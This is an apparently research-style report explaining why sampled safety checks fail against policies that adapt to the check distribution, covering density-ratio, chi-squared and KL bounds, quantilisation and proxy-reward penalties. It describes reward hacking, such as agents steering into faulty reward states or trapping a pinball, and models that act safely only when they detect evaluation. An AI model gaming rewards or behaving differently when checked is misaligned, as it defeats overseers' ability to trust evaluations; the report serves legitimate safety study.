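# Why sampled bound checks lose their guarantees against a policy that adapts to the check distribution

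## What does a sampled bound check establish, and on what assumptions?

A sampled bound check is a statistical test of whether a learned system keeps some quantity, such as an error or a reward, within a stated limit. A checker draws inputs at random and runs the system on each one. If the quantity stays within the limit every time, the checker can calculate an upper bound on how often the system breaks it. Engineers tested hardware this way long before machine learning, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) lists mechanical and electrical engineering as typical fields for the method. AI developers particularly need it because a neural network usually has too many possible inputs to test them all, and nobody can determine its behaviour by reading its parameters.

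The resulting bound applies to the distribution from which the checker drew the inputs. Many learned systems choose actions that influence which inputs come next, so training can produce a system that spends most of its time on inputs the checker rarely drew. The bound would still be true, but it would have little to do with what happens in use.

### Policies, reward functions and violation sets

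A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions or outputs, and is now usually a trained neural network. A reward function assigns a number to each state the agent reaches or each action it takes, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied two such policies. One drove a simulated racing car and earned reward for speed along the centre of the track. The other kept a simulated human body on its feet and earned reward in proportion to the height of the head. The car failed if it hit a wall, and the body failed if it fell, meaning that its head was below a fixed height. For each random check, the researchers generated a track or a starting pose, ran the policy from it, and recorded whether a failure occurred.

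The checker draws test inputs from the check distribution, D. For the car, D is the procedure that generates random tracks. The use distribution, Q, is the distribution of inputs that arise when developers train the policy further or deploy it. The violation set, B, contains every input on which the system breaks the stated limit. The violation rates D(B) and Q(B) are the probabilities that an input drawn from D or Q, respectively, falls in B. The checker runs n checks and accepts a chance δ of error.

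"Input" here includes the random seed as well as the prompt, because a language model picks its words partly at random and so gives different answers to the same prompt. With the seed included, B is a set of inputs whether the prompt is fixed or sampled. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, hold the prompt fixed and bound the probability of a harmful answer to it. Other researchers sample the prompts. These approaches bound different quantities, so a checker has to state whether the figure averages over random prompts, random answers or both.

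Suppose an agent moves among one million states. Its designers intend the reward function to return a number between 0 and 1 in every state, but in 100 states a fault makes it return 50. Those 100 states are the violation set B. The checker has no information about them and draws states uniformly, so D(B) is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that the true violation rate D(B) is at least p. A single random check then passes with probability at most 1 − p, and if the checks are independent, all n of them pass with probability at most (1 − p)^n. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), that probability is at most e^(−pn). Now set e^(−pn) equal to δ and solve, which gives p = ln(1/δ)/n. A system with a violation rate this high or higher would produce a clean run with probability δ at most. So a checker who responds to every clean run by reporting

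D(B) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n

will report something false with probability no greater than δ.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is nearly 3, and the bound becomes 3/n, which is the form doctors know. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. With 3,000 clean checks, the bound is 0.1%. Replacing (1 − p)^n with e^(−pn) barely changes the number of checks needed. For a rate of 0.1%, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses (1 − p)^n and needs 2,995 clean prompts, while Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses the exponential and needs 2,996.

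The faulty reward function passes all 3,000 draws of such a check with probability (1 − 0.0001)^3,000, or about 0.74. In roughly three runs out of four, then, the check finds no fault and certifies that at most 0.1% of states break the limit. The certified bound is correct, since the actual share is 0.01%.

| Clean checks (n) | Upper bound on D(B), 95% confidence | Chance that the faulty reward function passes them all |
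|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 95% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 81% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The two smallest sizes come from real test sets that Kaur examined. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a subset of the SafetyBench suite has 2,100 questions. The bottom row also shows what δ means. After 30,000 clean checks, the bound is just below the true rate of 0.01%, so the certificate would be false. This happens in one run out of twenty, the most that a δ of 0.05 permits.

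In a check with 95% confidence, the remaining 5% is a probability over the draw of the checks, not the probability that the system is unsafe given a clean run. That second probability also depends on what one believed before the run. Kaur calculates how far a clean run should shift that belief. A clean run of 520 prompts is about fourteen times less probable under a harm rate of 1% than under a rate of 0.5%, which is real evidence for the lower rate. The same run is weaker evidence when both rates are smaller. It is 0.77 times as probable under a rate of 0.1% as under 0.05%, which hardly favours either.

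Rare failures also require many checks, since bounding a violation rate at a small value ε takes on the order of 1/ε of them. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive at least that many miles, and by the formula above about three times as many for 95% confidence. The same problem arose even in their simulated standing task, where the typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish). To have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, a tester would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training took. When the researchers used random testing to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the agent, 36 versions had never failed by the end, so the tests could not rank those 36.

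The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues use, still gives a bound when a few checks fail. It is computed from the exact binomial probabilities for any number of failures. With no failures, its upper end has the same form as the zero-failure bound.

A limit may also concern an average, such as the mean reward per state, for which the standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (Hoeffding, 1994; first published in 1963) derives bounds that depend only on the ranges of the quantities summed. If n independent draws all lie between 0 and a, the true average exceeds the sample average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/a²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for n gives a²·ln(1/δ)/(2t²). Showing with 95% confidence that an average in [0,1] is at most 0.001 above the sample average therefore takes about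 1.5 million draws. That is some 500 times what the zero-failure bound needs for a rate of 0.1%, because the inequality has to cover every distribution of values in the range. The range must also be known in advance, and in the million-state case it is in doubt. If rewards can reach 50, the same precision takes 2,500 times as many draws. Even then, the average under D would barely show the fault, since the 100 faulty states add only 0.005 to the mean reward over all states.

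Both results assume independent draws, which is often doubtful in practice. Test authors tend to write prompts in families, from a template or as paraphrases of one another, and a model that handles one member of a family tends to handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of prompts n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. The problem is harder with human testers who adapt as they go. Kaur counts a hundred probes from one expert, each shaped by the answer to the last, as a single trial.

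Testers can also count the wrong unit. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published documentation for Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled per prompt. These figures allow a bound on the share of prompts that can produce a flagged response, but users receive responses, and the documentation does not give the number of flagged responses.

### From the checks to use

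Suppose someone trains a policy on the faulty reward function in episodes of 100 steps. A policy that never enters a faulty state can earn at most 100 per episode, while one that reaches a faulty state in 20 steps and stays there for the other 80 earns at least 4,000. Training increases total reward, so it will strongly favour the second behaviour once the policy has found it. The resulting policy visits 100 states in an episode, 80 of them in the violation set, so the violation rate in use, Q(B), is 80%.

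The certificate's 0.1% is correct for a state picked uniformly from the million, while the 80% applies to a state picked from those the policy visits. The violation rate is 8,000 times higher when states are picked the second way. In general, how far the rate can rise depends on the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an input is under Q than under D.

Repairing only the faulty states that the check finds would not help much. The check finds at least one in about a quarter of runs, but this would usually leave 98 or 99 others, and one is enough for the policy to violate the bound. Even if only one of the million states were faulty, 3,000 uniform checks would miss it with probability 0.997, and a policy that could reach that state in 20 steps and stay there would still spend 80% of its time in violation.

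For a bound on D(B) to serve as a bound on Q(B), three assumptions have to hold:

1. The inputs that arise in use follow D.
2. The policy, or whatever else the checker is testing, was fixed independently of the sampled checks.
3. The policy behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking it.

A clean run cannot confirm any of these. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for tests of dangerous capabilities. They prove that their audit is valid for the success probabilities it samples. The audit does not test whether those probabilities also cap what the agent can do once deployed, a premise they call the transport assumption.

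**The check assumes that inputs in use follow D.** This assumption can fail even without any learning. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who collects 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, the accuracy in use would be 90.7%, so neither measurement would match it even though both testers counted correctly. Srivastava gives a more extreme example of a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

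Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the users' queries. This is limited evidence that test sets differ from real use, because these benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers and Kaur had no large sample of real attacks to compare them with. Even without such measurements, we know that a clean run puts no upper limit on Q(B) unless some assumption links D to Q, since a violation set can have a D-probability arbitrarily close to zero and a Q-probability arbitrarily close to one.

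Deployment can differ from the checks in its structure as well as its mix of inputs. A capability test often splits a dangerous task into milestones and tries the agent a few times at each, whereas a deployed agent may make many attempts in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out a case with four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. From this record, they conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for at least 169 deployment attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed.

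**The policy was fixed independently of the checks.** The derivation of the zero-failure bound treats B as a set that is fixed before the checker draws any states. If B can depend on the draw, the step to (1 − p)^n fails. In an extreme case, a programmer sees the 3,000 sampled states and corrects the reward function on those states alone. The function may then return 50 on every other state, which makes D(B) about 99.7%, yet the check passes every time. Training can have a milder version of this effect, and each reuse of the same checks during training loosens the bound further. Uesato and colleagues tested their finished agents on the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. One humanoid agent passed all of them but still fell from other starting poses. The requirement also applies to the checker's choices. A checker who keeps drawing batches until one has no failures, and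 reports only that batch, can no longer claim 95% confidence in the bound.

**The policy behaves the same when nobody is checking.** A test environment may differ from real use in ways a model can detect, such as its phrasing or an artificial-looking file system. Srivastava models this as an internal switch that is almost always off during evaluation and often on in deployment. When the switch is off, the model's outputs are identical to those of a safe model, so a clean record describes only the behaviour with the switch off. Counting a task's surroundings as part of the input would fold this assumption into the one about D. This report lists it separately because a checker might match the mix of tasks in D to the mix in use perfectly and still learn nothing about a policy that recognises the check.

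In the million-state case, only the assumption about D fails. The designers fixed the reward function before the checker drew any states, and it returns 50 in a faulty state whether or not it is being checked. The assumption about D fails for a different reason than it does for the car in the snow. The weather doesn't depend on where the car's weaknesses are, but the trained policy ends up in the faulty states because the error there raises its reward. Whoever designs D therefore can't count on the shift away from D being mild or unrelated to B.

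### How violations come to sit where D is thin

A system can have a low violation rate under D and a high one in use for two reasons, which are easy to confuse.

One is steering, in which the policy moves the agent into the violation set. This changes Q but not the violation set, and it is what happens in the million-state case. The policy need not make any error by the standard of its training, since it collects exactly the reward the designers' function assigns.

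The other is neglect, where the policy, or a learned reward function, is wrong only on rare inputs because errors there were not penalized during training. Training on samples from D corrects frequent mistakes because they repeatedly lower the measured score, but rare mistakes provide few examples to learn from. An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would fall only two or three times in as many episodes as the entire humanoid training run. Uesato and colleagues found that the humanoid's reliability did not improve steadily over training, which they attribute to the scarcity of observed failures. When they trained the racing car on tracks with sharper turns than those in D, which penalized its errors during training, its failure rate dropped about twentyfold.

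Neglect could also have produced the fault in the million-state case. If the designers had fitted the reward function to 3,000 labelled states drawn uniformly, there is a 0.74 probability that none of the 100 faulty states would have been labelled, leaving the fitting procedure without data to correct the values there. A fresh uniform check of 3,000 states would miss the fault with the same probability.

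Neglect alone does not weaken the guarantee as long as use follows D, because the neglected inputs are then rare in use as well and the bound on D(B) applies. The errors become frequent only if something outside changes, such as the arrival of winter or, in another of Srivastava's examples, of a group of users who write mostly in the toxic language that the evaluation data hardly contained. Steering can make errors frequent without any outside change. The combination is the worrying case, because training a reward function on samples from D leaves errors in regions where samples are sparse, and training a policy on that reward function then leads the agent to them.

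### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The certificate in the million-state case is an average-case guarantee, meaning it bounds how often violations occur under one named distribution. The full claim is that a state drawn uniformly from the million returns a reward outside [0,1] with probability at most 0.1%. The words "drawn uniformly" are necessary because they limit the claim to D. Without them, it becomes a vague claim about the reward function, and a reader will naturally assume it covers the states encountered in use.

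A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, or for every strategy the policy might follow. "No state returns more than 1" would be a guarantee over inputs, and "no policy earns more than 100 in an episode" would be a guarantee over strategies. Both are false here, and a single faulty state that an agent can reach and stay in would be enough to make them false. If the guarantee over inputs held, B would be empty, so Q(B) would be zero for every Q, however training changed the policy.

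Sampling can deliver the stronger kind of guarantee, one that covers every input, when the number of states is finite. With a million states under the uniform distribution, each state has a weight of one in a million, so a bound on D(B) below one in a million rules out even one faulty state. At 95% confidence, that bound takes about three million draws that find no fault. Reading the reward of each state once takes one million reads and leaves no chance of error. Nobody can list all possible prompts or camera images, so a guarantee over every such input has to come from some form of proof.

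Some results combine the two kinds. The bound of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues covers every strategy a deployed agent might use on their chain of milestones, including strategies with memory, random choices and help from a user. It holds provided the chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the audited figure, whatever has happened before. An average pass rate is not enough to meet this condition. For example, suppose a hidden coin flip with a 1% chance of heads decides at the start whether the agent will succeed at everything or at nothing. An audit that starts afresh for each attempt would measure a 1% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance that an agent that keeps its progress will pass two milestones in two attempts, but the true chance is 1%.

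## How much can the violation rate rise when inputs in use differ from the checks?

To turn a bound on D(B) into a bound on Q(B), we need to know how far Q is from D. Statisticians measure this distance in several ways, and some give much tighter bounds on Q(B) than others when violations are rare.

To keep the sums simple, we assume the number of possible inputs is finite, and write D(x) and Q(x) for the probabilities of input x under D and Q.

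### Three bounds on Q(B)

The density ratio at x is Q(x)/D(x). If it never exceeds C, then Q(x) ≤ C·D(x) for every x in B, and adding these up over B gives

Q(B) ≤ C·D(B).

The exact rise, Q(B)/D(B), is the average density ratio over B, with each input weighted by its probability under D. In the million-state example, the violation rate went from 0.01% to 80%, so the average is 8,000. The largest ratio can be much higher. If the trained policy visits only one of the 100 faulty states, the ratio is 800,000 there and zero at the other 99. Since nobody knows in advance which inputs are in B, a developer has to cap the ratio everywhere, and a cap that allows this policy must be at least 800,000.

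The chi-squared divergence averages over all inputs instead of looking at the worst one:

χ² = Σ (Q(x) − D(x))² / D(x).

It is zero when Q and D are the same and infinite when Q includes an input that D never produces. To get a bound from it, let 1_B(x) be 1 for inputs in B and 0 for all others. Then

Q(B) − D(B) = Σ (1_B(x) − D(B))·(Q(x) − D(x)).

Subtracting the constant D(B) in the first bracket changes nothing, because the differences Q(x) − D(x) sum to zero. Now multiply the first bracket by √D(x), divide the second by the same amount, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The first sum of squares is D(B)(1 − D(B)), and the second is χ². So

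Q(B) ≤ D(B) + √(χ²·D(B)·(1 − D(B))).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL = Σ Q(x)·ln(Q(x)/D(x)).

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Lumping all inputs into two groups, B and everything else, can only lower the divergence, which gives

KL ≥ Q(B)·ln(Q(B)/D(B)) + (1 − Q(B))·ln((1 − Q(B))/(1 − D(B))).

On the right-hand side, the terms that involve only Q(B) add up to at least −ln 2, because the entropy of a two-way outcome is at most ln 2. The term with 1 − D(B) is never negative, so we can drop it. What remains rearranges to

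Q(B) ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/D(B)).

The table shows how large each measure must be before a given violation rate in use becomes possible, when D(B) = 0.001, the rate that 3,000 clean checks certify. The KL column uses the two-group inequality, which is more precise than the final formula.

| Violation rate in use, Q(B) | Density ratio on B | Chi-squared | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
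| 10% | 100 | 9.8 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 500 | 249 | 2.8 |
| 80% | 800 | 639 | 5.0 |

A distribution reaches these values if and only if it raises the probability of everything in B by one factor and lowers the probability of everything else by another, so no better bound is possible from the same information. The formula with ln 2 is easier to use but loose at low violation rates. At D(B) = 0.001, it allows a violation rate of 10% even when KL is zero, although Q(B) must then be 0.1%. It is more accurate at high rates, giving 4.8 nats for a rate of 80%, compared with the exact figure of 5.0.

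In the million-state example, D(B) is ten times smaller, and a violation rate of 80% requires a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of at least about 6,400. A policy that always takes the same 20-step path to the same faulty state has a higher KL, 12.7 nats, because it visits almost none of the states that D covers.

The three measures differ most in how many checks they require to certify a low violation rate in use. Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that Q(B) is at most 0.1%. If the density ratio is at most 10, D(B) has to be below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 checks without a violation to show. If the chi-squared divergence is 1, D(B) has to be about one in a million, which takes three million. If the KL divergence is 1 nat, D(B) would have to be smaller than e^(−1000), and the number of checks would have more than 400 digits. KL grows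 only with the logarithm of the ratio, so a policy can put a thousandth of its inputs in a region that D almost never produces and add only about one nat.

A KL limit that looks tight for each token (a word or piece of a word) can also be loose for a whole response, because the KL divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. An allowance of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 nats over 500 tokens, which is enough for a policy to always answer from a set of responses that D would produce about once in 72 billion attempts.

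### A bound on the rate does not bound the size

The bounds so far limit how often violations occur, but not how large they are. If no reward can exceed 50, a violation rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.05 to the average reward per state. If rewards have no maximum, even a tiny violation rate can add any amount. The sampled check in the million-state example only records whether each reward lies between 0 and 1, so it would still have passed 74% of the time if the faulty states had returned five billion instead of 50.

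Bounding the average size of violations in use requires assumptions about their sizes under D, and these assumptions must be stronger when the measure of distance is weaker. If the density ratio is at most C, the average size under Q is at most C times the average under D, so the average under D only has to be finite. Replacing 1_B with the violation size in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the average rises by at most √(χ²·variance), which requires a finite variance under D. KL requires a stronger condition than finite variance, namely that the probability of large violations under D falls at least exponentially with their size.

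This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers fit a reward function to people's judgements of responses, then train the model to increase that reward while penalising its KL divergence from the model they started with. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this kind of penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution, target average reward and KL limit above zero, there is another distribution that reaches the target within the limit.

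The construction moves a little probability far out into the tail. Suppose that under D a reward error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so that the average error is 2. If a policy makes errors above 10,000 happen once in 1,000 outputs instead of once in 100 million, the average error rises to about 22, while the KL divergence from D is only 0.011 nats. Moving the probability further out produces the same rise with even less divergence. If the policy makes errors above a million happen once in 100,000 outputs, the average error is again about 22, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats. If the stated limit were a million, the violation rate in use would be 0.001%, and a checker who looked only at the rate would see little wrong.

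Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the reward function's errors are heavy-tailed and the true value of responses is light-tailed, the measured reward can grow without limit while the true value stays no better than the starting model's. If the errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the average reward. If they are also independent of true value, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow too, provided that true value has no upper limit.

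The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, but training may not find them. The researchers also found no clear heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, then used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would discourage it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out larger rewards elsewhere.

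A simple remedy is to bound the reward. If the designers of the million-state example capped every reward at 1, a faulty state would be worth no more than a good one, and the 4,000 points per episode would shrink to at most 100. Capping does not make the reward correct, and it can do harm when large values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, so it has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

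### Quantilisation

Developers can measure how far a policy has moved from D after training, or they can use a method such as quantilisation to choose its actions so that the density ratio stays bounded. Jessica Taylor devised quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2015) announced it as a safer alternative to maximising expected utility. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions of human demonstrators. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction t of the distribution's probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability. With t = 0.1, it imitates a random choice from the best 10% of demonstrations. With t = 1, it imitates the demonstrators, and as t approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions they might take.

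Let D be the trusted distribution and Q the quantiliser's. Each action in the top fraction has probability D(a)/t, except that an action on the boundary may have less, and every other action has probability zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/t throughout. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/t)·Σ D(a)·c(a),

so the expected cost is at most 1/t times what it is under D. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this is the density-ratio bound with C = 1/t. A certificate that D(B) is at most 0.1% then implies that a quantiliser with t = 0.1 breaks the limit at most 1% of the time. The proof does not use the location of B, so the bound holds even if the violations are exactly the actions with the highest reward. In that worst case the quantiliser reaches the bound, whereas a maximiser would always choose a violation.

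A similar bound holds when a system draws n independent outputs from D and uses the one with the highest reward. The chosen output can be a violation only if at least one of the n outputs is, so the violation rate Q(B) is at most n·D(B).

Taylor also proved that when the true cost function is unknown, a quantiliser earns the most expected reward of any policy Q whose expected cost is at most 1/t times that of D for every non-negative cost function. Since the cost could be nonzero for only a single action a, Q must satisfy Q(a) ≤ D(a)/t for each action. The best policy under these caps gives the highest-reward actions their maximum probability, in order, until the total reaches 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

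Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what this result assumes. Carey defined true performance as the reward the designers wrote down plus a hidden part they left out, and assumed that demonstrators lose at most k from the hidden part on average. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantiliser that samples from the best fraction t of demonstrations loses at most k/t from it. With k = 1 and t = 0.1, the bound on this loss is 1 for imitation and 10 for quantilising, so quantilising has the better guarantee only if the best 10% of demonstrations beat the average written reward by more than 9.

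The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose demonstrators choose two actions equally often, one with a hidden loss of a million and the other with a hidden gain of a million, so they lose nothing on average. A policy that chooses the first action 60% of the time loses 200,000 on average, and larger hidden values would make this loss arbitrarily large. Carey proved that exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee in this case. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, depending on the numbers.

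In the forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019), Carey considered which case is realistic. A fully autonomous agent with a general task may have very large effects in both directions, which rules out a guarantee for quantilising. A narrower task might fit Taylor's assumptions if the agent needs to do only somewhat better than a person and the demonstrations show everything that the written reward leaves out. Carey also explained that adding a bonus for likely actions is no substitute for quantilising, because an agent that maximises reward plus the bonus tends to settle on one action and take it every time. If that action is rare under D, the density ratio is very large, and any hidden loss there grows by the same factor.

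Carey tried quantilisation on three video-game and robot-control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the experimenter counted as cheating. Quantilisers trained on human demonstrations did better than the reinforcement learners on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, quantilising clearly helped only in the hopping task, at t = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The pinball task was the only one where the hidden part had an upper limit and the guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated a quantiliser and had a limited sample of demonstrations, so the proof did not strictly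 cover them.

The fraction t also has to apply to the whole sequence of actions. Quantilising each step separately with t = 0.5 keeps the ratio at 2 per step, but the ratio for a 100-step sequence can reach 2^100. In one of Taylor's examples, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution D chooses by coin flip. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under D. But if another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and runs them as a program, a million trades can encode a program that coin flips would essentially never produce.

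### Penalising chi-squared divergence over visited states

Quantilisation protects against every non-negative cost, even when the reward function has nothing to do with what the designers want. Most reward functions are related to what the designers want, at least in ordinary conditions, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this to guarantee improvement. It compares the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the unknown true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving. D is now the distribution of states and actions that the base policy visits, and Q is the one that the trained policy visits, with later steps counting for less in both. The only assumption about the proxy is that it has a correlation r above zero with the true reward under D. The two can differ by any amount in rare states.

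Measure each reward in standard deviations under D, and let g be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r)·(g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)),

provided the trained policy never visits a state and action that the base policy never visits. The proof uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the bound on Q(B). The part of the proxy that does not follow the true reward has variance 1 − r² under D, so moving from D to Q can inflate its average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must reflect a gain in true reward. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 4, for example, a proxy gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of about 0.70, while a proxy gain below 0.87 guarantees nothing.

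The result suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Unlike the usual RLHF penalty, this one uses chi-squared instead of KL, and it compares the states the policies visit as well as the actions they choose in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a penalty on differences in action choice alone cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, an agent leaves a good state for a bad one and can never return. If its chance of leaving rises from 1% to 2% per step, the action choices in the good state diverge by only about 0.004 nats. But with a matching discount on later steps, the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from one half to two thirds. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response to each prompt. They can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where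 the surroundings also affect what comes next.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway fast but left everyone on the ramps waiting. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomato-watering game |
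|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in every setting. The chi-squared penalty also beat the usual KL penalty in every setting, though only slightly for the chatbot. The figures are medians over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. The researchers chose that strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do.

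Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpened the bound. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under D, find the one that is worst for a given policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. With rewards measured in standard deviations as before, the guaranteed gain becomes

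r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² accounts for the movement away from D that a policy needs to gain any proxy reward. In the example with r = 0.9, χ² = 4 and g = 1.5, the guarantee rises from 0.70 to 0.77. In experiments on the same five settings, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw's method and stayed competitive on the true reward. A developer still has to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues picked the value that gave the best worst-case result, which is feasible but does not show that the real correlation is that high.

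Liu and colleagues also found a practical problem that matters for rare violations. Both methods estimate the density ratio by training a second neural network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In the original implementation this network received too little training, and some policies visited states that the base policy never visited, which makes the true chi-squared divergence infinite, so the guarantee does not apply. More training reduced the problem. In the pandemic and insulin settings the network detected no such states, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. The ratio is estimated from samples, so the estimate is least reliable where a sampled check is also weakest.

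### What staying close to D costs

A cap on the density ratio limits good actions as much as bad ones. If an excellent plan has probability one in a million under D, a policy with its ratio capped at 100 can use it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. If D never produces the plan, the policy can't use it at all.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that the chi-squared guarantee has a similar ceiling: the guaranteed gain in true reward is at most √χ²·(1 − √(1 − r²))/r standard deviations. At χ² = 4, this is 1.25 for a correlation of 0.9 but only 0.31 for a correlation of 0.3. They also construct cases, for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, where some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward but the guarantee never rises above zero. Their method would then give no reason to leave the base policy. This limit may partly explain the pandemic results, where the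 chi-squared penalty gained about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, compared with more than four fifths in traffic and insulin dosing. Some of that shortfall must come from the proxy, which left out the political cost of lockdowns.

### When the trusted distribution is unsafe over long horizons

These methods rely on violations being rare under the trusted distribution, but a rate that is low for one decision may not be low for a whole deployment. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 63%, even if the policy copies the trusted distribution exactly. Checks on short episodes can also miss harm that develops slowly.

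The trusted distribution is often a model's imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a policy can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. A policy that copies the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation but an infinite one from the people.

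In familiar situations, more data would correct this, but Cohen and colleagues argue that new situations will keep arising. They prove a result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will start maximising reward. Both fit the existing data equally well. The second needs a slightly longer program, and each extra bit halves its weight. If the addition takes 200 bits, a policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward by any means has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 139 nats over the agent's whole remaining lifetime. Spread over a million actions, that is about 0.00014 nats per action.

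More training data hardly helps, because the KL penalty depends on the complexity of the simplest new event, which Cohen and colleagues prove grows extremely slowly with experience. No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so the theorem applies to neural networks only by analogy. When the researchers fine-tuned a language model under a KL penalty, it exploited simple behaviours to which the base model still gave some probability. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

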